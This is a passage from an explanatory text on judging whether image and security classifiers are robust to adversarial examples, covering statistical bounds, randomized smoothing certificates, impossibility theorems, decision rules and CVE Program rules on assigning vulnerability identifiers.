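With some errors in the sample, the bound is higher. One error in 3,000 trials gives an upper limit of about 0.16%. An assessor can also calculate a lower limit in the same way, by finding the error rate at which so many errors would be unlikely. For a criterion that allows an error rate of 0.1%, with each limit at 95% confidence, the possible results are:

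| Errors in 3,000 trials | Verdict on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | Within the limit |
| 1 to 6 | Undetermined |
| 7 or more | Above the limit |

The number of trials has to be fixed in advance. An assessor who sees one error in 3,000 trials might decide to continue to 4,743, where one error would be good enough if that number had been planned from the start. But accepting either no errors in 3,000 trials or one in 4,743 gives the classifier two chances to pass. If the true error rate is exactly 0.1%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing it from 5% to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more. An assessor who wants the option of continuing can use a sequential test, which sets stricter limits at each stage to account for the extra chances.

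An error rate within the limit may still be too high if an attacker can try repeatedly. If 3,000 error-free trials show that the rate is below 0.1%, an attacker with 300 attempts might still have up to a 26% chance of at least one success. Keeping that chance below 5% requires about 17,500 error-free trials. These trials should also use the most damaging input the assessor's attacks can find, since error-free trials on an unaltered photograph reveal little about an altered one.

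### From random noise to a certificate

A classifier that is robust to random noise can be used to build one that is robust to attacks, even if it isn't robust to attacks itself. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would most often give to copies of the input with random noise added. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each pixel.

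To see why g resists attacks, suppose f labels at least a share p of the noisy copies of an image "cat", where p is more than half. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of r, the whole distribution of noisy copies shifts by r in one direction. The old and new distributions overlap, so f must still label many of the new copies "cat", though how many depends on where f makes its errors.

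The worst case for the defender is an f that labels everything "cat" up to a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path, and everything beyond it "dog". Errors beyond the boundary do the most damage because the copies there become relatively more common after the move. Only position along the attacker's path now matters, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve moving towards a boundary.

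Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. The boundary starts σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the attacker's change, it is closer by r, so the share of copies still labelled "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This value exceeds one half when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius, R. For any smaller change, "cat" remains the most common label, whatever the base classifier does elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified if only p is known about f. With more than two labels, the formula is R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper limit on the share of any other label. Setting q = 1 − p gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p) again.

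| Share labelled "cat" | Φ⁻¹ of the share | Radius if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 84.1% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 99.993% | 3.81 | 1.91 |

### Calculating one radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample. Their program first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies and uses a binomial bound to find a lower limit on p. The copies must be fresh because the chosen label may have done well in the first sample by luck. If the lower limit is half or less, the program does not issue a certificate.

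They allow a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, which is stricter than the 5% used above. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.91. If 99,000 of the copies agree instead, the radius falls to about 1.1.

A radius of 1.91 is large for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing every value by 8 steps is an L2 change of 1.74, which is within the radius, so the certificate covers the entire perturbation set for an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. But in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4 steps is an L2 change of about 6.1, well outside the radius.

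The calculation assumes the best possible sample, so no image can get a radius above 1.91 with these settings. A million copies would raise this maximum only to about 2.17. Adding more noise raises the maximum much faster but makes the images harder to classify. The table shows this trade-off for Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, which they tested on 500 images.

| Noise, σ | Largest possible radius | Radius tested | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
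|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing's main advantage over the verifiers used for deterministic certificates is that it makes no assumptions about the network's design. It only has to run the network many times, so the network can be very large. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

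Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so up to 10 false ones among 10,000 would be unsurprising. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy, though they found the correction for these errors negligible. A criterion that accepts these certificates should state the permitted chance of error and the number of noisy copies.

### The smoothed classifier in use

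The certificate applies to g, which takes a vote over every possible noisy copy. A product can only approximate g by taking the vote over a sample of copies. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program uses far fewer copies than their certification program, and it abstains if the vote is too close. With a permitted error of 0.1% and noise of 0.25, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

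An attacker can make abstentions much more common. A change just inside the certified radius may leave "cat" with barely more than half of the votes, and a small sample can't reliably detect such a narrow lead. The certificate is still correct, since "cat" is the most common label, but the product gives no answer. The criterion therefore has to specify whether an abstention counts as an error. It should count as one for a spam filter that delivers any message it can't classify, but if a person reviews every uncertain case, the harm may only be a delay.

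Repeated attempts are a problem here as well. A permitted error of 0.1% per answer gives an attacker up to a 26% chance of at least one wrong label in 300 attempts, even inside the certified radius. Using the same noise every time would stop retries from helping, but Lucas and colleagues point out that it also invalidates the certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can search for a change that fools those particular copies. In their experiments, PGD did about equally well against fixed and fresh noise once the vote used at least five copies. This is encouraging, but evidence from one attack can't replace a proof. An operator who wants to keep the certificate can instead lower the permitted error to 0.017% per answer. This keeps the chance of a wrong label in 300 attempts below 5%, but it requires more noisy copies or leads to more abstentions.

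## Turning results on many inputs into one verdict

A witness or a certificate settles the question for one input. After testing 1,000 inputs, an assessor has up to 1,000 results and needs a rule for turning them into one verdict. Under the simplest rule, a classifier is vulnerable if anyone finds a single adversarial example. In practice, this makes every image classifier vulnerable. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 1,800 of the 10,000 test images, so that classifier would get the same verdict as one that fails on all 10,000.

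The rule also makes the verdict depend on the size of the test. Suppose an attack can succeed on one input in 1,000. A test on 100 inputs has a 90% chance of finding no witness, while a test on 10,000 will almost certainly find one. An error rate doesn't have this problem, because a larger test only measures it more precisely.

### Theorems about unavoidable errors

Some theorems show that adversarial examples are unavoidable if the data satisfy certain assumptions. Where those assumptions hold, any strict limit on the error rate would be unfair.

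Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Take a label, such as "cat", that the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of real cat images anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole cube have a density of 1. A random cat image is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

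1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give this bound, with a misprint in the original exponent corrected here. It holds for every classifier because, in a cube with many dimensions, any region that fills at least half of the cube is close to nearly every point in the cube, whatever the region's shape. The region where the classifier answers something other than "cat" fills at least half, so most points are close to it.

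If cat images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and an ε of 1 would be enough to fool any classifier on at least 99.3% of them. In a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 1 changes a typical colour value by less than 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Real cat images are not spread evenly. Suppose they use only half of the range of each of the 3,072 colour values. U is then at least 2^3072, and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 26. The theorem therefore guarantees errors only when the attacker can nearly erase the picture, since an ε of 27.7 is enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey.

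Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real images cluster by fitting a box around each class and calculating its volume. For 32-by-32-pixel photographs of vegetable seeds, the average result corresponds to about 10^-1067 of the cube, and the boxes shrank much further at higher resolutions. For changes of the size that fooled their networks, the bound was below zero. The volumes are rough because calculating them required adding many altered copies of each photograph, but the bound fails by a very wide margin.

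Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth function generates each image from a list of d random numbers drawn from bell curves, as some image generators do. Smooth means here that moving the list by a distance of 1 changes the image by at most L. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images on which a change of size η can alter the classifier's answer is at least

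1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L this is 83%. If d is 100, L is 1 and a typical image has an L2 norm of about 10, a change with a fifth of that norm is enough.

Fawzi and colleagues also estimated the limit for CIFAR-10, using a generator trained on its images. They found that for any classifier, changes of at most 10% of the typical image size are enough to alter the answer on at least a quarter of images. For the adversarially trained network they tested, changes of 0.2% were enough, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier 50 times more robust by this measure.

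Both theorems apply even to a perfect classifier because, unlike the error-region definition, they count any changed label as an error, even if the new label is correct for the changed image.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, work from actual images, so they need no assumptions about how the data are distributed. If a cat image and a dog image are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them. The classifier has to give that image one label, so it gets one of the two originals wrong. Suppose there are five cats and five dogs, and at most two such pairs can be formed without using an image twice. Under attack, every classifier errs on at least 2 of the 10 images. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes, the largest possible set of pairs gives the exact minimum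 error if the classifier can be any function.

They applied this to 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Under the L-infinity distance, the minimum error was almost always zero. The exception was at an epsilon of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image grey and no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Why a strict limit is not unfair

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, extend the point to all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart under L-infinity, or about 54 steps. Moving each image by 8 steps closes at most 16 of the 54. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

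Building that classifier requires knowing the full region each class occupies, which nobody does, so the proof doesn't show how to train it. The distances also come from a sample, and closer pairs may exist outside it. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that networks trained on variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes still differed in robust accuracy, so distance is not the whole explanation.

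*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) explains how such results fit with the impossibility theorems. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a tiny part of the space, and that one does exist if all classes are concentrated and well separated. In one of the paper's examples, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous and a classifier with a single flat boundary is robust.

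Estimates for CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates that, for classifiers with a small, fixed amount of ordinary error, error under attack at 8/255 could be as low as 6.3%, compared with an earlier estimate of 18.1%. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives a less optimistic limit by assuming that classifiers make most of their mistakes on images whose labels are doubtful. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

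So the theorems are weak grounds for excusing a CIFAR-10 classifier that fails a strict limit at the usual epsilon, but they also don't show that anyone can currently train one that passes. A useful criterion has to measure how often a particular classifier errs.

### Five rules and how to game them

| Rule | The classifier passes if | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on attacked error | At most a stated share of all inputs get a wrong label under attack | Correct answers, with or without an attack |
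| Ceiling on excess error | The attack adds at most a stated number of percentage points to the ordinary error rate | Losing little to the attack |
| Worst-class rule | Attacked error stays under the ceiling in every class | Even protection across classes |
| Minimum attack cost | Fooling a stated share of inputs takes at least a stated change, number of queries or amount of money | Expensive attacks |
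| Harm-weighted error | The errors, each multiplied by the harm it does, add up to less than a stated total | Avoiding the worst errors |

Pal and colleagues mention a simple case in which a useless classifier meets a ceiling on attacked error. If 95% of the inputs are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has an attacked error of 5% at any epsilon, so it would pass a 10% ceiling. A developer can get a similar result by filling the test set with easy inputs, so the criterion has to specify the test set in advance.

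The worst-class rule rejects the "dog" classifier, which is wrong about every cat, but it needs many more inputs. Suppose each of ten classes has a true attacked error of 45% and the test contains 100 inputs per class. By chance, the worst class will have a measured error of about 53% on average, so a 50% ceiling would often reject a classifier whose true error is below 50% in every class. A developer can also hide a weak class by merging it with a strong one, for example by replacing "cat" and "dog" with "pet".

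Excess error is the easiest of these measures to game, because an inaccurate classifier has less accuracy to lose. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained networks of the same design by several methods and measured them on CIFAR-10. The table compares adversarial training with training based on interval bounds, at an epsilon of 8/255.

| Training | Ordinary error | Attacked error | Excess |
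|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 21.3% | 64.1% | 42.8 points |
| Interval bounds | 51.5% | 64.5% | 13.0 points |

If the limit on excess error is 20 percentage points, only the interval-trained network passes. But it misclassifies about half of the inputs even without an attack, and under the attacks it was no more accurate than the other network. A classifier that gives every input the same label would also pass, because attacks can't change its label and its excess error is therefore zero.

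The rewritten version of CERT/CC's statement has a milder form of this flaw because its test is whether at least half of the correctly labelled images have witnesses. The attacks succeeded on 54% of those images for the adversarially trained network and on 27% for the other. Counting errors over all images avoids the problem. Attacked error can never be lower than ordinary error, so limiting attacked error also limits ordinary error.

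Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues record the smallest mean squared change per pixel value at which their attack succeeds on 90% of images, which is close to measuring the minimum change an attack needs. A figure like this can hide many inputs that are vulnerable to much smaller changes. Suppose that 89% of one classifier's inputs fall to a change of 1 step and the rest need 20 steps, while every input of a second classifier needs 10. Fooling 90% of inputs takes 20 steps for the first classifier and 10 for the second, although an attacker would much rather face the first. An assessor who cares about the easiest targets should instead measure the change needed to fool 5% or 10% of inputs.

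The unit of cost matters as well. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the 90% cost fell from 0.000242 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000432 at 400 by 400. The typical change to a colour value fell from about 4 steps to 1.7, which makes the larger images look easier to attack. But they have 39 times as many values to change, so the L2 distance rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, which makes them look harder. A criterion that set one minimum cost for both resolutions could favour either network, depending on the unit.

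Harm-weighted error comes closest to what an operator cares about, but it depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose two malware detectors each face 1,000 files, some of which attackers have altered. Detector A misses 30 malicious files and blocks 20 harmless ones, while detector B misses 5 and blocks 145. B makes three times as many errors, but if a missed malicious file does 100 times as much harm as a blocked harmless one, B's weighted total is 645 and A's is 3,020. A has the lower total only if the ratio is below 5. A developer who sets the ratio after seeing the results can therefore choose which detector ranks first. Publishing the ratio at which the ranking changes lets readers judge whether the choice mattered.

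For most criteria, a ceiling on attacked error is the best basis for the verdict, with an additional ceiling for each class if some classes are rare or important. A ceiling is easy to check, and witnesses and certificates both provide direct evidence of whether it is met. Harm weights are worth adding if the operator can justify them before the test.

### Choosing the ceiling

A ceiling on the error rate should reflect how much harm the errors would do in use. It should be low if an attacker can choose among many originals and needs only one success. Suppose an attack works on 5% of malicious files and the attacker has 20 unrelated files to try. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so a 5% error rate gives little protection. The same rate is much more reassuring if the attacker has to alter one particular input, such as a specific road sign.

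The error rate an operator can tolerate is a separate matter from what current classifiers can achieve. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection has an attacked error of at least 24.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so all 98 classifiers there would fail a 20% ceiling. That ceiling can't be used to rank them, but it may be right for an operator who can't tolerate more errors.

### An invented test of 1,000 inputs

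Suppose an assessor tests an imaginary classifier on 1,000 inputs, with these results:

| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 50 |
| Right at first, but with a valid witness | 380 |
| Right, with a certificate | 430 |
| Right, with neither a witness nor a certificate | 140 |

The classifier gets at least 50 + 380 = 430 inputs wrong under attack, or 43%. If all 140 unsettled inputs also have undiscovered adversarial examples, the total is 570, or 57%. The true attacked error on these inputs is between 43% and 57%.

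The assessor has already recorded errors on 43% of the inputs, so a 40% ceiling looks exceeded. If the ceiling is 50%, the verdict is undetermined because it depends on the unsettled inputs. If the ceiling is 65%, the classifier is robust, because the error rate would stay below 65% even if every unsettled input turned out to be an error.

That last verdict is correct for these 1,000 inputs, but the classifier will meet others in use. Another random sample might have contained fewer weak inputs. The usual 95% interval for a share of 43% measured on 1,000 inputs is

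0.43 ± 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,000)

or 39.9% to 46.1%. The lower end is just under 40%, so the evidence doesn't quite establish that the ceiling is exceeded on inputs in general. The same calculation for the worst case of 57% gives an upper end of 60.1%. Sampling error therefore widens the range of possible error rates from 43–57% to about 40–60%.

| Ceiling | Verdict on these 1,000 inputs | Verdict on inputs in general |
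|---|---|---|
| 35% | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 40% | Vulnerable | Undetermined |
| 50% | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 58% | Robust | Undetermined |
| 65% | Robust | Robust |

The criterion has to specify whether the verdict applies to a fixed list of inputs or to a larger population. The CIFAR-10 test images are a fixed list, so a verdict about them involves no sampling error. A verdict about the emails that a filter will receive next month needs the wider range, which allows for sampling error, and a random sample of such emails. If the test set contains ten near-copies of each message, 1,000 inputs provide little more information than 100 distinct messages.

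The verdict also depends on the confidence level, so two assessors with identical results could disagree. The interval above leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Allowing a 5% chance at the lower end, as in the one-sided bounds used earlier for random classifiers, raises the lower limit to about 40.4%, which changes the verdict under a 40% ceiling to vulnerable.

The remedy depends on the cause of the uncertainty. At 50%, the assessor needs better attacks or more verification time for the 140 unsettled inputs, because a larger sample with the same unsettled share would still leave the verdict undetermined. At 40%, the assessor needs more inputs. About 1,050 would have been enough if the share of errors had stayed at 43%, but the assessor would have had to choose that number in advance.

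### Published networks at two epsilons

The same method works on any network published with its ordinary, attacked and certified accuracy. Papers on certified training usually report all three, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still does. MTL-IBP, one of the better methods in Mao and colleagues' comparison, mixes adversarial training with interval bounds. They used it to train one CIFAR-10 network for an epsilon of 2/255 and another for 8/255.

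| | Trained and tested at 2/255 | Trained and tested at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 78.82% | 54.28% |
| Accuracy under attack | 67.69% | 36.02% |
| Certified accuracy | 64.41% | 35.41% |
| Range of attacked error | 32.31% to 35.59% | 63.98% to 64.59% |

With a 50% ceiling on error, the network tested at 2/255 is robust and the one tested at 8/255 is vulnerable. The test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error is only about ±0.9 percentage points and changes neither verdict. With a 65% ceiling, it could change the verdict on the second network, which meets the ceiling on the test images but whose error on new images could be as high as 65.5%.

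These are two different networks, so the comparison doesn't show how one network's results change with epsilon. We can partly work this out from the published figures, because a witness at 2/255 is also valid at 8/255, and a certificate at 8/255 also holds at 2/255.

| Network | Attacked error at 2/255 | Verdict with a 50% ceiling | Attacked error at 8/255 | Verdict with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
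| Trained for 2/255 | 32.31% to 35.59% | Robust | 32.31% to 100% | Undetermined |
| Trained for 8/255 | 45.72% to 64.59% | Undetermined | 63.98% to 64.59% | Vulnerable |

The 45.72% is the second network's ordinary error, the only lower limit available at 2/255. Running an attack and a verifier on each network at the other epsilon would narrow both of the wide ranges. Until then, applying a verdict from one epsilon to the other is a guess. Published tables make this mistake easy because neighbouring columns can describe different networks. *LipNeXt* (2026), for example, trains separate ImageNet networks for L2 limits of 36/255 and 1 because the two limits are so far apart.

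*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one CIFAR-10 network at three L2 limits. The network has a controlled Lipschitz constant, so each image's certified radius shows whether the image is certified at each limit. The network mislabels 18.4% of images without an attack. The paper's comparison with other networks lists no accuracy under attack, so 18.4% is also the lower bound on error under attack.

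| L2 epsilon | Certified accuracy | Range of attacked error | Verdict with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 70.6% | 18.4% to 29.4% | Robust |
| 72/255 | 57.2% | 18.4% to 42.8% | Robust |
| 108/255 | 42.5% | 18.4% to 57.5% | Undetermined |

At 108/255, an attack could determine the verdict by finding enough witnesses to raise the known errors above 50%. If it found few, the assessor would need a more precise verifier to certify some of the remaining images.

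A network can also stay undetermined because it is hard to verify. The network that Mao and colleagues trained adversarially for 2/255 had an error of only 27.6% under attack at that epsilon, compared with 32.3% for the network trained with MTL-IBP. But their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they put its certified accuracy at about zero. Under a 50% ceiling, the adversarially trained network is therefore undetermined, while the MTL-IBP network is robust despite having more known errors. This is a real drawback of requiring proof, because an operator choosing between the two would have to weigh a guarantee against lower error under attack. Later attacks have overturned past defences, which is a good reason to value the guarantee. For 8/255, Mao and colleagues trained a separate network adversarially. Under attack it was wrong on 64.1% of images,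 including the 21.3% that it mislabelled without an attack. An assessor can therefore call it vulnerable under the same ceiling without any certificates.

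## Deciding whether a weak model makes a product vulnerable

A classifier that exceeds its error ceiling is vulnerable in the research sense, but the product that uses it is vulnerable in the security sense only if the errors let someone violate the product's security policy. The CVE Program, which maintains a public list of identified vulnerabilities, has written rules for deciding whether a flaw qualifies. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) apply these rules and assign the identifiers. Many CNAs are suppliers that handle flaws in their own products.

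Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, has a two-part definition of a vulnerability. The first part covers an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the second covers a set of conditions that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", which is also CERT/CC's wording. The first part could cover almost any product that contains a classifier, because NIST counts every induced error as a violation of integrity, but the more detailed rules narrow it considerably.

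In these rules, "must" marks an obligation, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability use "should", so two CNAs can follow them and still disagree.

### Which errors count

Rule 4.1.2 recommends against treating a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. Its examples of security impact are more access for the attacker, less availability of the target, or another violation of security policy. A wrong label has no such impact until the product acts on it.

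The threshold that turns a score into an action can itself be the flaw. Suppose a door lock ships with a threshold of 0.5, and a printed photograph of the owner scores high enough to open it. Under rule 4.1.3, CNAs should treat default settings that enable direct exploitation as vulnerabilities. If the lock ships with a safe threshold of 0.8 and the owner lowers it despite clear documentation, CNAs should not treat the lowered setting as a vulnerability. An assessor therefore has to test the default threshold, even if the product offers a safer one.

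Physical attacks don't count under rule 4.1.4 unless the product has a specific security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against them. It is unclear whether the rule covers stickers on a stop sign. Its examples involve stealing or damaging a product, or getting at its processor or memory, but someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the car, so a CNA could reasonably decide that the rule doesn't apply. If it does apply, the verdict depends on whether the carmaker claimed that the system copes with altered signs.

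Rule 4.1.6 matters most for security classifiers. Under it, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors seem to fall under this rule. Without it, every spam message that got through could lead to a request for an identifier. But with it, a malware detector can fail a strict test, such as the 5% limit in the earlier template, and still not qualify for an identifier.

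The rule sets no threshold for "fundamentally ineffective". A product would be a good candidate for the exception if it relied on a defence against adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy. A filter that misses 40% of altered messages is harder to judge, so a criterion for filters should set the threshold in advance.

Nasr and colleagues' attack on Magika could send a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner, and a CNA could still judge it either way. The CNA could call the attack a bypass of imperfect detection and decline to assign an identifier. It could also argue that letting a fallible classifier decide which scanner checks a file is a specific design flaw, which the service could fix by running the PDF scanner more often.

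### Changes over time and doubtful cases

Another reason to date a verdict on a product is that the product can become vulnerable without anyone altering it. Rule 4.1.13 lets CNAs recognise new vulnerabilities that result from changes in the world, such as growth in computing power that makes an old cryptographic algorithm insecure. Improvements in attacks on classifiers closely resemble such changes. A service that relied on a limit of 50 queries would have lost much of its protection when Liu and colleagues' attack more than doubled the success rate within that limit.

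When a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still can't reach a clear decision, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an identifier so that people can refer to the issue. An identifier is therefore weaker evidence of vulnerability than a "vulnerable" verdict under a strict criterion. Rule 4.2.2.1 still recommends assignment only where the CNA has reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, so an assessor without a witness has nothing to identify yet. If the assessor has a witness that opens a lock, but experts disagree about whether the lock's maker ever promised to stop such an attack, the CNA should assign an identifier.

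The supplier's opinion also carries more weight when it accepts a vulnerability than when it denies one. Other CNAs should agree with an acceptance, but if a supplier that is a CNA declines to assign an identifier for a publicly disclosed flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation higher in the programme must make its own determination.

### How many vulnerabilities one weak model contains

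Under Rule 4.1.9, CNAs are to consider whether flaws are independently fixable, meaning that a supplier could fix one without fixing the other. If an attack produces 600 witnesses against one classifier and retraining the model is the remedy for all of them, they are evidence of one vulnerability. A bug that makes the product skip large images would be a separate vulnerability, because the supplier could fix it without changing the model.

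Several products may contain the same model. Under rule 4.2.13, products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, and products that don't should get different ones. The rule mentions code, not weights, but ten apps with the same weights file would presumably share an identifier. If each app's maker had trained its own model, the apps would get up to ten identifiers, even if the same attack worked on all of them.

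Rule 4.2.14 covers products that become vulnerable by using another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use it, each known vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. If the CNA is unsure, it should assign separate identifiers. This rule is central to deciding whether a training method, as well as a product, can have a vulnerability.

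### Error rates as a security policy

Few suppliers write down which classification errors their security policy forbids. Spring and colleagues suggest that the policy might be the rates of false positives (harmless inputs flagged) and false negatives (harmful inputs missed) that the operator tolerates. An attacker who can submit inputs that would otherwise be rare may raise the error rate above the tolerated level, which would violate the policy.

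The idea turns a vague expectation into a number, but the number is hard to apply. Suppose a mail service tolerates missing 3% of spam, and it currently misses 2,000 of the 100,000 spam messages it receives each day, or 2%. A spammer then finds an altered message that always gets through. If the spammer sends 500 copies a day, the service misses 2,500 of 100,500 messages, or about 2.5%, which is within the policy. The service violates the policy if the spammer sends at least 1,031 copies a day. The filter has the same flaw in both cases, so whether it counts as a vulnerability would depend on how many copies the spammer sends.

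A system can also have a low average error rate and still fail completely on a particular input. A face login might accept only one random stranger in a million, which meets its stated limit, while a particular pair of printed glasses opens it every time. Hardly anyone wears those glasses, so they barely change the average, but the login is meant to keep out the kind of person who would print them.

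Both problems are smaller if the policy limits errors on inputs that an attacker has chosen. The mail service could require that a spammer with a specified level of access and effort get no more than 5% of messages past the filter that it would otherwise block. This is the same ceiling on error under attack, applied only to the harmful error. The flaw then counts as a vulnerability as soon as someone demonstrates it, no matter how many spam messages exploit it.

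An unwritten policy remains a problem because one analyst may assume that a filter's users tolerate 2% of spam and another that they tolerate 5%, and neither can look up the answer. Spring and colleagues also acknowledge that security analysts can find it difficult to reason about policies based on probabilities. Analysts more often deal with policies such as "only an administrator may read this file", which a single counterexample violates.

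### Gradient descent under the old and new rules

Spring and colleagues asked whether CERT/CC, which is a CNA, could justify giving a CVE identifier to VU#425163, its own note on neural networks trained by gradient descent. They used the CVE Program's earlier rules, version 3.0.

Under the first ground in the earlier rules, the product's owner could settle the matter by accepting the flaw, but nobody owns gradient descent. The cryptographic algorithm MD5 at least has a published specification from a standards body, and the CVE list has an entry for its weakness. Spring and colleagues relied instead on the rules' two other grounds, violation of a security policy and negative impact. They applied their suggestion about error rates to the security policy ground. On negative impact, they considered it likely that, with so many systems trained by gradient descent, some would suffer a security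 impact even if others did not.

They then had to decide whether to assign one identifier or many. Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for most decimal numbers, also has known errors that can lead to vulnerabilities. But programmers know how to handle those errors safely, so each program that mishandles them gets its own identifier. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the rules called for a single identifier for the method itself. They found no obstacle in the remaining rules and concluded that the note seemed to deserve an identifier.

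Several of them, along with analysts at CERT/CC, were still doubtful, partly because of the lack of an owner. They pointed out that attackers can reach some models much more easily than others, so the use of gradient descent doesn't show that a system is exploitable. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE identifier within a set time, and the only known remedy here was to add layers of protection around the model. Many of the analysts preferred to treat the problem as a type of weakness. The paper makes no final recommendation.

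The 2026 rules seem to favour separate identifiers. Rule 4.2.14 keeps the old distinction, so the result again depends on whether there is a secure way to use gradient descent. If "secure" means that the trained model resists adversarial examples, the case for a single identifier is still fairly strong, because a CIFAR-10 network lost much of its ordinary accuracy when it was made certifiable at 8/255. But the rule is about how a product uses the method. A product can use a weak model securely if an attacker gains nothing from the model's errors, or if a person checks every decision. On that reading, each vulnerable product needs its own identifier and the training method needs none. A CNA that can't choose between the readings should also assign separate identifiers, the rule's default in cases of doubt.

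### Identifiers for trained models

Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to trained models. Their example was two widely used person detectors that failed to detect someone wearing a T-shirt with a certain printed pattern. Unlike an algorithm, a trained model has a version and may stay in use for years. An identifier could also come with specific advice. For instance, a site that uses the detectors to spot intruders could switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools infrared is harder to make than a printed shirt.

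In 2020, they believed that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. The main difficulty is that every released model would then have an open vulnerability identifier. They expected no more than several hundred of these identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers assigned in 2019. They also worried that researchers would stop sharing models if an identifier seemed to discredit their work.

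NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models in nearly all cases. It divides the proposed cases into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour that all models share. It places adversarial examples in the last group. In NVIDIA's view, the model is working as designed, and the fault lies with an application that fails to detect or limit hostile inputs.

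NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database carries out the commands correctly, and the flaw is in the application that passed them on. To decide whether a model deserves an identifier, NVIDIA proposes two questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users to find and fix it?

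NVIDIA answers no to both in almost every case. It makes an exception for a model that someone has poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger causes errors. Such a model is a particular file that users can look for and remove. CVE rule 4.1.8 also lets a CNA treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability.

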